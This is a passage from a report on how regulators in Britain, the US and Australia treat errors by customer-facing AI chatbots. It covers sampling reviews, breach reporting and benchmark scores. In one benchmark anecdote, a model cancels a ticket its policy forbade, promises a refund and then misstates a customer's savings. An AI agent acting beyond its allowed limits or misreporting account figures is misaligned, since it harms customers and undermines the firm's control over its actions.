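Careful procedures may count for more under general rules. The licence condition to treat customers fairly leaves suppliers to work out how to comply, and Ofgem says it may consider a firm's use of recognised AI standards when assessing compliance. A supplier with good controls might therefore persuade Ofgem that a single wrong answer, quickly corrected, was not unfair treatment. The same argument would hardly work for a bill for the wrong amount.

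The guaranteed standards should apply to AI unchanged. If a scheduling agent sends an engineer on the wrong day, the supplier has missed the appointment and should pay the customer £40, as if a clerk had made the mistake. The supplier might blame its software vendor as a third party beyond its control, but under Ofgem's guidance a firm cannot outsource responsibility for fairness.

In June 2026 Ofgem asked the industry what evidence would show that AI systems work in practice and that firms detect failures promptly. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) reports that the sector lacks a shared understanding of what counts as enough evidence and has few ways to monitor AI systems in real time. The exercise was exploratory and introduced no new requirements. Ofgem suggested that firms might use technical testing, monitoring or independent audits, in proportion to the risk.

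OPSS has already settled how many meters to test, who tests them and what result leads to their removal. Chatbots would need much more frequent tests. Meters of one type change slowly enough for OPSS to wait six years between samples of electricity meters, but a supplier can replace its language model or rewrite the model's instructions overnight, and an earlier sample may then be a poor guide to the answers customers receive.

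## Customer conversations in finance: sampled review by US brokers and breach reports in Australia

Financial firms have to check what they tell customers far more often than energy suppliers check meters. US brokers must keep their written messages to customers and review them, mostly by sampling. Australian financial firms must report certain breaches to their regulator, and at first these included a single misleading statement to one customer, even if the customer lost nothing.

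### What American brokers must review

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, writes conduct rules for its member firms and enforces them. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience:

| Category | Audience | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days | Before or after sending, under the firm's own procedures |
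| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 days | A registered principal must approve it before use, with some exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Before or after sending, under the firm's own procedures |

A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA. The main exceptions to prior approval are posts in interactive online forums, and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise both the same way as correspondence.

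FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to have written procedures for correspondence, suited to its business, size, structure and customers. The procedures must identify complaints, customers' instructions, messages about their money and securities, and any subject that other rules require the firm to review. The firm decides how much other correspondence to read based on the risk. If it does not read everything before sending, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that they follow the procedures.

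For each review, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Merely opening a message does not count as a review. A principal may delegate reviews to unregistered staff but remains responsible for them.

The supervision rule sets no minimum percentage for the sample, but the 2026 findings in FINRA's *Communications with the Public* criticise firms that reviewed electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches. They also criticise firms that did not review messages in other languages in which they did business.

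A firm's duty to supervise is separate from its duty to be accurate. Its supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, which allows for some errors. But the ban on false or misleading statements covers any communication, so a single reply can break it even if the firm's procedures were good.

### Is a chatbot's reply correspondence?

In May 2024 FINRA said that chatbot messages could fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and number of recipients. A reply written for one customer about her own account is most naturally correspondence. If the chatbot sends the same paragraph promoting a fund to 26 customers in a month, the paragraph is a retail communication, and a principal should have approved it before the first customer saw it.

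A firm can't know in advance which answers will reach a 26th customer. A language model also varies its wording, so 26 customers might receive 26 paraphrases of one sales pitch, and FINRA's answer does not cover paraphrases. If each wording counts separately, a chatbot that talks to thousands of people will almost never produce a retail communication. If wordings with the same meaning count together, the firm would need approval for answers the chatbot has not yet written. A firm might argue that its chatbot is an interactive forum and therefore exempt, but FINRA's example of such a forum is social media.

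FINRA has applied its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminded firms that the rules are meant to be technology neutral, and that a firm using AI to review correspondence should have policies on the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors. Firms must retain chatbot sessions with investors.

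In July 2026 FINRA proposed dropping the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the requirement is hard to apply to AI, partly because of the speed and volume of messages. Under the proposal, each firm would decide which categories need approval, considering factors such as the complexity of the product, whether the message makes a recommendation, and the firm's history of problems. The standards for content would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. FINRA took comments until 11 September.

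### What prior approval misses

Human approvers miss some non-compliant communications, as FINRA's filing reviews show. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, mostly about investment products such as funds, and a principal must approve each one before it is filed. From 2023 to 2025, firms filed 172,898 communications after first use, and FINRA's staff judged 10 per cent of them non-compliant. They judged 24 per cent of the 4,501 filed before first use non-compliant. New firms accounted for most of those failures, with 69 per cent of their 1,295 filings judged non-compliant.

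These rates show that advertisements approved by a qualified person can still fail FINRA's standards one time in ten. They do not measure how often brokers mislead individual customers. The standards also require balance and adequate disclosure, so a non-compliant advertisement may contain no false statement.

FINRA's staff replied to each filing with a letter, which gave reasons if the communication failed review. With more than 17,000 failures in three years, FINRA is unlikely to have fined firms for more than a small fraction of them. In 2025 staff took 15 business days on average to review a communication filed after first use. Firms have ten business days to file, so a misleading advertisement could run for about five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA.

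Gupta, a data scientist who works on financial models, responded to the proposal in the comment letter *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). Gupta argues that firms should supervise the AI model that drafts messages, because reviewing any single message is "theater" when the model drafts ten thousand. Before launch, a firm would test the model for things the rule prohibits, such as misleading claims about performance. After launch, it would monitor live output, with set thresholds for escalation. People would read high-risk messages, such as those about complex products, and the firm would sample the rest. Staff independent of the business using the model would assess the model.

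This would suit shared errors better than scattered ones, because nobody may ever read the one message that misled a particular customer.

### The chance of finding ten errors in 50,000 messages

Suppose a broker's chatbot sends 50,000 messages a month, ten of them seriously wrong, and the firm reviews a random 2 per cent. Each wrong message has a 98 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the review misses all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent.

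| Share reviewed | Messages read | Chance of finding none of the ten | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1,000 | 82 per cent | 0.2 |
| 10 per cent | 5,000 | 35 per cent | 1 |
| 26 per cent | 13,000 | 5 per cent | 2.6 |
| 50 per cent | 25,000 | 0.1 per cent | 5 |

The table's figures apply only if reviewers recognise every error they read. Even then, the firm would have to read 13,000 messages a month for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and it would still miss most of them.

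A sample of 1,000 messages is much better at measuring common errors. If 5 per cent of messages were wrong, the sample would contain about 50 of them, and the firm could estimate the true rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the sample contained no errors, the firm could be 95 per cent confident that there were fewer than 150 errors in the whole month. As with the American lending registers, the estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of messages the firm reads, but the proportion of harmed customers it finds depends on the share of messages it reads.

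Reviewers are more likely to find errors if they choose messages by risk. Suppose eight of the ten wrong messages are among 5,000 that mention fees or withdrawals. If reviewers read 900 of those and 100 random messages from the rest, the chance of finding none of the ten falls from 82 to about 20 per cent, for the same amount of work. This depends on the firm guessing correctly where the errors are, and the 100 random messages are its only check on that guess.

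Software can read all 50,000 messages. Suppose a checking program catches 80 per cent of the seriously wrong messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag about eight errors and 500 sound messages, so staff would read about half as many messages as before and find 40 times as many errors. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent, they would read 2,500 sound messages. Automated graders make mistakes, and the firm has to measure how often before it relies on figures like these.

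Full review would improve redress most, because the firm could identify most of the misled customers and compensate them without waiting for complaints. Full review might not satisfy the supervision rule by itself, though. FINRA accepts AI tools as part of a supervisory system, but a registered principal must conduct the reviews of correspondence, and the record must identify the reviewer. A principal who oversees the program and decides what to do about flagged messages would face less regulatory risk than one who leaves everything to the software.

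### Reporting breaches in Australia

An Australian firm that found eight misleading messages would also have to consider whether to report them. Since October 2021, financial firms have had to report significant breaches and certain other matters to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses and supervises them. According to the Law Council of Australia, the legislation automatically treats a breach of the ban on misleading or deceptive conduct in financial services as significant. A licensee therefore had to report a misleading statement made to a single customer, however small the consequences.

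HSF Kramer's *State of play ASIC gives breach reporting relief* (2023) describes considerable confusion about the breach reporting requirement and strain on the industry's resources, with no clear benefit to consumers or the regulator. Law firms that advise licensees have reason to stress the burden, but Bright Law's *ASIC Breach reporting relief* explains that ASIC changed the requirement in response to concerns that it produced a large volume of reports with little intelligence value. A regulator that receives a report of every isolated slip may find it harder to notice the reports that matter.

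From 20 October 2023 ASIC exempted breaches that affected one customer, or the joint holders of one product, and caused no financial loss. In February 2025 ASIC proposed a second exemption for breaches that affected up to five consumers, cost them no more than A$500 in total, and were over and repaid within 30 days. After consultation it doubled all three limits, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC issues additional targeted relief under the reportable situations regime* (2025). The wider exemption began on 27 June 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia* records, and Mondaq's *Further relief for licensees under the reportable situations regime* lists its conditions:

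1. The circumstances behind the breach give rise to only one reportable situation, or one group of them.
2. The breach affects, or is likely to affect, no more than ten consumers.
3. Their total loss is no more than A$1,000.
4. The firm puts the breach right within 60 days.

The 60 days run from when the breach first occurred, so a firm that discovers an error on day 70 has already missed the deadline. In a related change, ASIC now requires firms to report investigations only if they last more than 60 days, up from 30.

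The exemption removes the duty to report a misleading statement, but the statement is still a breach. The American "tolerance cure", by contrast, makes a mortgage lender's estimate compliant. Both rules give firms a reason to look for errors and repay customers quickly.

Without an exemption, a firm that reads every chatbot message has more breaches to report than one that reads 2 per cent and finds none. The exemption lets the careful firm avoid most of the extra reports if it acts quickly, while the other firm will probably never learn what it should have reported.

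### Are a chatbot's scattered errors one breach?

The exemption should apply if a chatbot misstates one customer's withdrawal fee and the bank refunds A$40 two weeks later, but it clearly does not apply if an out-of-date fee schedule misleads 10,000 customers.

Scattered errors by one model are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot misleads ten customers in a month and the bank repays them A$90 each. If the errors are unrelated, each may qualify for the exemption separately. If they share an underlying cause, they form one group with ten customers and a total loss of A$900, just inside the limits. An eleventh customer would put the whole group outside the limits.

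A bank would prefer to treat every wrong answer as a separate accident. ASIC could reply that the errors share a cause, because the bank used one model with one set of instructions for every customer. That argument is stronger when the same kind of question repeatedly gets wrong answers, as in the airline tests of GPT 5.4, where failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A prudent bank would group errors by topic and report a group once it affected more than ten customers.

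### Efficiently, honestly and fairly

Licensees also have a general duty to do "all things necessary to ensure" that they provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Read literally, this duty would make a licensee liable whenever a service went wrong. ASIC tested how far the duty goes in a case against Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia promised some customers that it would waive their monthly account fees, then charged them anyway, in breach of its contracts. ASIC made two main arguments in the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2022). It argued that listing a fee on a customer's statement misleadingly implied that the bank was entitled to charge it. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Systems and processes*, it also argued that the bank had breached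 the general duty by not having adequate systems to apply the waivers without failure.

Justice Downes, who later imposed the AGL penalty, dismissed the case on 29 November 2022. She held that the general duty "must accommodate the possibility of error", since otherwise it would demand perfection instead of a reasonable standard of performance. She said the bank did not need error-free systems, and that Parliament would have written perfection into the statute if it had wanted it (Bright Law's *Case note* quotes the passage).

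She also rejected the claim that the statements were misleading. According to Money Management's *ASIC case against CBA dismissed by Court*, she found that an entry conveyed only that the bank had charged a certain fee on a certain date, and that the customer should check it and report any mistake. The bank admitted in its terms that it "can get things wrong" and promised to correct its errors. So the customers could claim their money under the contract, but the bank had not broken the financial services law.

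The ruling is less helpful to firms than it first appears. Justice Downes set no test for how good a licensee's systems must be, and the bank won partly because of how ASIC ran the case. ASIC offered no expert evidence on bank systems, and its case might have been stronger with evidence of what other banks' systems achieved. Gilbert + Tobin's *ASIC not immune requirements properly particularise penalty claims* reports that the judge also agreed that ASIC had not set out its allegations in enough detail.

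Earlier the same year, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Securities Limited* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia declared that CommSec, the bank's share-trading arm, had breached the same duty between March 2015 and June 2020. The court based this on 13 items of conduct and on failures in systems, processes and people that CommSec had identified in its own analysis of the causes. The law firm Allens observes that courts have taken a pragmatic approach to the duty where licensees contested liability. The two rulings suggest that a licensee can make some errors without breaching the duty, but that a long record of failures it has itself traced to weak systems is a breach.

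For a bank with a chatbot, the general duty is one of the few conduct rules under which a low error rate could be evidence of compliance. ASIC would probably need to show that the bank's testing and monitoring fell below what a competent bank would do, and the bank could defend itself with its own sampling records. Those records could also help ASIC if they showed that the bank knew about a recurring fault and didn't fix it.

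The ban on misleading conduct leaves less room for error. A chatbot that tells a customer she does not qualify for a fee waiver makes a definite statement about her rights, whereas a line on a bank statement reports a charge and leaves the customer to check it. A bank could not count on a court treating the two alike.

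## Language models in British retail finance: the FCA's position

Like the Australian duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, Britain's Consumer Duty allows some error without saying how much. The FCA, which enforces the Consumer Duty, has said that it will not punish every mistake firms make with AI, but it has not set an error rate below which a firm is safe from punishment.

### The Consumer Duty

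The FCA's Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products then on sale. Its central rule is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must deal with customers in good faith, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

The rule concerns a firm's conduct, which the FCA judges by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm selling the same product to the same kind of customer. In its 2022 guidance on the Duty, the FCA accepts that firms cannot prevent all harm and that one customer's bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. UPC's typing error would therefore probably not have broken such a rule, though it did break the EU ban on misleading practices.

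Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. Each firm chooses its own measures, but it must check whether any group of customers is doing worse than the rest. Suppose a bank's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations, 5,000 of them with customers who write limited English. If it misleads 8 per cent of those customers and 0.5 per cent of the others, its overall error rate is under 0.9 per cent, but customers with limited English make up nearly half of the 875 misled and only 5 per cent of the total. The FTC's separate limit for each campaign stopped telemarketers from hiding such differences, but the FCA leaves firms to find them themselves.

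If a firm discovers that its own conduct has caused foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action, which can include compensation, without waiting for complaints. A bank that reads its chatbot's conversations and finds that it gave 200 customers the wrong fee will generally have to put things right for all 200.

The number of errors affects an FCA fine only indirectly, because the FCA does not set a fixed fine per misled customer. Under its penalty policy, it usually takes between 0 and 20 per cent of the firm's revenue from the relevant line of business, depending on how serious the breach was, and then adjusts the result for factors such as cooperation.

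Individual managers can also be liable. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator would use the Duty and the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. To discipline a manager for a breach in their area, the FCA must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Records of testing and monitoring would therefore be the manager's best protection.

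### Rathi's statement of December 2025

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, spoke about mistakes with AI at the Financial Times Global Banking Summit in early December 2025. Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) reports that he said the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong" and called for a "different relationship between regulator and regulated". He said the FCA would still step in over egregious failures that firms left unaddressed. He explained that the FCA had avoided AI-specific rules because the frontier of the technology moves every three to six months.

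Rathi was talking about sanctions. He did not say that a wrong answer is lawful or that the customer who receives it has no claim. He gave no figure and did not define "egregious", so a firm cannot tell from his remarks how many errors would be too many.

The qualification about unaddressed failures suggests that a firm's response may matter more than its error rate. Suppose one bank's chatbot misleads one customer in 10,000 about early repayment charges, and the bank has known for six months without fixing it. A second bank's chatbot misleads one customer in 500 for two days before the bank switches it off and repays everyone affected. On Rathi's account, the first bank is more likely to face FCA action, despite its lower error rate.

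Rathi's conference remarks set out an enforcement priority and commit the FCA to very little. They are looser than Ofcom's abandoned three per cent figure, which appeared in a formal policy. But they give firms no number to mistake for a permitted quota, the way call centres mistook Ofcom's.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA had already set up AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out new systems with its support. It is for firms ready to launch an AI application, while the FCA's sandbox is for those still experimenting. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each. Applications for the first group were open from July to September 2025, and the FCA planned to start work with those firms in October. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join.

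Applicants to the programme need a well-developed use for the system and a plan for testing it. The FCA considers the model, the controls around it and the staff who oversee it, and discusses with the firm how to evaluate them together. There is no pass mark, and participating firms remain responsible for complying with the rules.

The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of the programme, which was to last about 12 months. The report could be a good source of real error rates, since the firms are using their systems with actual customers. But 10 or 20 firms that volunteered and worked closely with their regulator will probably have lower error rates than the industry as a whole.

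### The Treasury Committee and the Mills Review

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the FCA, accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI systems they are responsible for. It also wanted stress tests designed around AI.

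The FCA had told the committee that it preferred to regulate by principles and outcomes. In the UK Parliament transcript, Rusu explains that the regulator had taken time to consider how AI affects consumers and firms. After the report, the FCA promised further guidance (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026) but kept its position on new rules. In October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that it would not ask for new legislation either (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

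Meanwhile the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) appeared on 6 July. Mills expects firms and customers to hand more decisions to AI systems, which will start transactions and carry them out within agreed limits. The review makes seven recommendations, which HSF Kramer and Retail Banker International list between them:

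1. Secure the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that do not, and adapt it to AI.
2. Strengthen coordination across the whole financial system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.
4. Expand the AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing.
5. Lay the foundations for AI agents that act for customers.
6. Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision.
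7. Develop a trusted AI service, in the public interest, that improves people's financial capability.

According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, Mills left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, but the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The third recommendation is the most relevant to error rates, since a regulator that monitors autonomous models will need to measure how often they go wrong.

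### Guidance in October and November 2026

The FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, taken from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and AI Lab, and covers consumer outcomes, governance and operational resilience. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples introduce no new requirements and deal with matters such as testing results across different groups of customers.

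The examples are likely to influence supervision even though a firm that departs from them breaks no rule. Ropes & Gray (2026) had expected the examples to become the practical benchmark for firms, and LawFuel advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with them and to have evidence ready. A firm that takes a different approach may have to explain to a supervisor why it is as good.

A month later the FCA turned to AI agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) sets out its expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a firm must understand how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks in real time. The firm remains responsible even if another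 company supplied the system. If customers use their own agents to deal with the firm, it has to work out how to recognise those agents, what the customers have allowed them to do, and how customers can get help when something goes wrong.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the FCA has told consumers they can authorise an agent either by approving each transaction or by letting it act alone within limits they have set. With a limit of £200 a month, the customer can lose no more than £200 in a month, however often the agent makes mistakes. Like Ofcom's rule against repeat calls on the same day, the limit works without anyone measuring an error rate.

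None of these publications appears to give an acceptable error rate. The committee did not ask for one. It wanted comprehensive guidance, which a set of examples only partly provides. A bank whose chatbot misleads one customer in 1,000 now knows that it should test the chatbot, break the results down by customer group, make someone responsible for it and correct its faults, but it must still decide for itself whether that error rate is low enough to launch.

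### Complaints, courts and later regulators

Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* lists the FCA's complaint-handling rules among those that apply to AI. A bank normally has eight weeks to respond to a complaint about its chatbot, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers and is free for the customer. The ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

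The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of each case, considering the law, the FCA's rules and good industry practice. A record of 999 correct answers does not help the customer who got a wrong one, and Rathi's promise not to pursue every mistake does not affect the ombudsman's decision.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that closing a fixed-rate savings account early will cost £50, and the bank then charges her £400. The ombudsman aims to put the customer where she would have been if the bank had told her the truth, and does not usually make a firm honour wrong information. If she would have kept the account open, the bank may have to reopen it or refund the charge. If she needed the money and would have closed it anyway, she may get only a modest sum for the upset. The tribunal in Moffatt's case used a similar test when it accepted that he would not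 have flown at the last minute had he known he would pay the full fare.

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring the ombudsman to treat a firm as having acted fairly if it had complied with the relevant FCA rules. This change would make the Consumer Duty's reasonableness standard much more useful to firms. A bank could then answer a complaint by arguing that its testing and monitoring were good, which currently makes little difference to the outcome. Customers would find it harder to get redress for an isolated error.

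The FCA gave customers no right to sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, but they can sue in negligence, or under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if a false statement led them to make a contract. Under that Act, the firm pays damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. A bank whose chatbot invented a rate would have difficulty proving this, because its own product terms would show that it did not believe the rate was correct.

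One FCA rule for investment business does take a firm's precautions into account. It requires communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, but a customer cannot sue a firm for breaking it if the firm took reasonable steps to comply. The FCA can still act on the breach.

| Who decides | Main question | How far a low error rate helps the bank |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, under the Consumer Duty | Did the bank act as a prudent firm would? | It is evidence of compliance |
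| Financial Ombudsman Service | What is fair and reasonable for this customer? | Hardly at all |
| Court, in a negligence claim | Did the bank take reasonable care, and did the customer lose by relying on the answer? | It is some evidence of care |
| CMA, under general consumer law | Was the answer misleading and likely to affect a decision? | It may reduce the penalty |

Rathi's words will not bind later leaders of the FCA, and the regulator has reviewed old conduct before. In January 2024 it opened a review of commission on car loans going back to 2007, though it had banned the most contentious kind only in 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected most of the customers' claims before it but upheld one because the relationship between lender and borrower was unfair. The FCA then proposed an industry-wide compensation scheme. If a bank keeps its chatbot's conversations for years, a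 stricter regulator could use them as evidence in a similar review.

### How well AI tools answer money questions

Many people ask a general-purpose chatbot about money instead of their bank, and the FCA treats those chatbots as outside its remit. Someone who loses money on a chatbot's advice therefore cannot normally go to the ombudsman. According to EconoTimes, respondents to an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026 were given the case of a person who had asked such a tool about investment options, and only 40 per cent knew that there was no formal route to recourse. In a separate FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, about 80 per cent of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing.

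There is less evidence on the quality of the answers. In November 2025 the consumer association Which? published a test of six AI tools, using 40 questions on subjects including money, law, health and travel. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored highest, with 71 per cent, and Meta AI lowest, with 55 per cent. ChatGPT, the best known, scored 64 per cent.

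The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000 when a person could pay only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake, and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

The scores are not error rates, because a tool could lose marks for an answer that was correct but unclear. Only some of the questions were about money, and forty questions are too few to measure rare errors. A tool that answered all forty correctly could still have a true error rate of about 7 per cent. The test is better evidence that some tools accepted a false premise in a customer's question. Bank customers also get figures wrong, so a bank testing its own chatbot should include questions that contain such mistakes.

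Developers have since replaced the models in these tools with much stronger ones, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the late 2026 models on British money questions. A bank's chatbot can also look up the bank's own terms, so its error rate on questions about fees should be lower than a general tool's. The FCA could resolve this uncertainty for banks by publishing error rates from AI Live Testing.

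### Would a fixed rate go out of date?

Firms have complained more about uncertainty than about strictness. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) describes regulatory expectations as shifting and uncertain. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked in its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, for clarity on how the Duty and the senior managers regime apply to particular uses of AI. Some members wanted the FCA to publish worked scenarios, while others thought it should clarify the rules only where a problem had been shown to exist.

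Uncertainty about what the FCA will tolerate harms small firms more than large ones. A large bank can pay lawyers to judge the limit and can absorb the fine if they are wrong. A small lender may keep a useful chatbot off its website, or launch a poor one because nobody has told it that an error rate of 2 per cent is too high. However, The Star attributes British banks' lead over European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents partly to the FCA's approach, so the lack of a numerical limit has evidently not deterred the biggest firms.

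Rathi replies that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (June 2026), he again described AI as evolving faster than traditional regulation. This argument is persuasive against rules that prescribe a type of model or a method of testing. It is weaker against a limit on errors, because the share of customers given the wrong fee means the same thing whatever software produced the answer. The FTC's three per cent limit on abandoned calls dates from 2003 and has remained in force through several generations of dialler.

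The FCA has better arguments against a single rate. A wrong branch opening time and a wrong answer about transferring a pension would count equally towards it. As models improved, a rate that was demanding in 2026 could soon allow far more errors than necessary, and firms might have little reason to do better. The FCA could meet both objections by setting separate limits for different subjects and reviewing them regularly, but it would need reliable data on current error rates to set them.

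The other main criticism is that the FCA supervises one firm at a time while many firms depend on the same few models. Suppose a supplier's update causes the chatbots of 20 banks to tell customers they have 30 days to report an unauthorised card payment, when the law allows up to 13 months. If each bank misleads 300 customers in 300,000 conversations, its error rate is 0.1 per cent, and it may reasonably treat the error as a small fault. Together the banks have misled 6,000 people, some of whom will give up money they could have claimed back.

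The Mills Review accepted the criticism and concluded that Britain's principles are a credible foundation but that supervision cannot remain firm-by-firm (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*). Rusu said in October that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. This would help the FCA to connect the 20 banks' errors if the banks reported them. But a bank with 300 misled customers might not consider the failure significant, and the FCA has not said how many misled customers would make it so.

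## How to measure a language model's error rate with customers

The FCA leaves each bank to decide whether misleading one customer in 1,000 is acceptable, but a bank can decide this only if it knows its own error rate. To measure it, the bank has to define an error, look for a few bad conversations among many thousands, and rely on human or software checkers that make mistakes themselves.

### What counts as an error

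A chatbot can tell a customer something false or leave out something the customer needed to know. If it can act on accounts, it can also charge, refund or cancel wrongly. It can miss a sign that a customer is vulnerable, such as a remark about a recent bereavement.

These errors need different checks. A reviewer can compare a statement with the firm's terms, and a program can compare a refund with the ledger. To spot an omission, the reviewer needs a list of what a complete answer must include, such as the charge in any answer about closing a savings account early. Failure to notice that a customer is vulnerable is probably the hardest error to judge. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an AI agent that questions and routes such customers, reports that automated grades agreed with human ones 76 to 92 per cent of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60 per cent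 on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

Different types of error also need different denominators. In a million conversations, perhaps 5,000 customers mention something that should change how the firm treats them. If the chatbot misses 1,000 of these, it has failed in 0.1 per cent of all conversations but with 20 per cent of the customers who needed extra care.

To avoid giving a wrong opening time the same weight as wrong pension advice, a firm can also sort errors according to their consequences and report a separate rate for each level:

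| Level | Consequence for the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | The chatbot gets a branch manager's name wrong |
| Minor | Lost time | It gives the wrong closing time, and the customer makes a wasted journey |
| Serious | Loss of money or a right, which the firm can restore | It tells a customer that her cancellation period has ended when she has a week left |
| Severe | Harm that a refund cannot undo | A customer says he depends on a home dialysis machine, and the agent disconnects his electricity anyway |

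In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combine the frequency and severity of violations in one safety score. They weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 0.25 per cent, though few firms would consider them equally safe. The researchers leave the safety score out of their overall reliability measure because averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

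### Tests of customer-service agents

The best-known public test of customer-service agents is *τ-bench* (2024), which the AI company Sierra maintains. In each task, a language model follows instructions to play a customer. The agent has a policy manual and tools for looking up and changing records. A program then checks whether the database ended in the correct state and whether the agent told the customer certain required facts.

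OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that routes requests to AI models, describes some typical failures. A customer asked the older model GPT-4o mini to cancel a cheap airline ticket that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. In one run the model cancelled it and promised a $208 refund, and in another it refused. In a different task it made five cabin changes correctly, then told the customer he had saved $14,965 when the right figure was $23,553. Like UPC's typing error, the wrong figure was a false statement about an account whose records were correct.

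*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026) gives recent models' average scores over three attempts at each task on a Japanese version of the test with corrected tasks.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 per cent | 84.5 per cent | 99.4 per cent |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 per cent | 81.6 per cent | 98.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 per cent | 83.0 per cent | 90.9 per cent |
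| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 per cent | 78.9 per cent | 79.5 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3 per cent | 77.5 per cent | 84.5 per cent |

Banking has proved harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) sets 97 tasks that depend on a library of 698 documents, with an average of 18.6 documents needed for each task. In one, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first, but many agents took the requests in the order the customer made them. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. Even when agents had exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7 per cent, so they often misapplied rules they had been given.

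Scores on these tasks have since doubled. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports 37.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, and by December 2026 Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 per cent. Voice agents have improved even faster. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, when the best text agents scored about 85 per cent.

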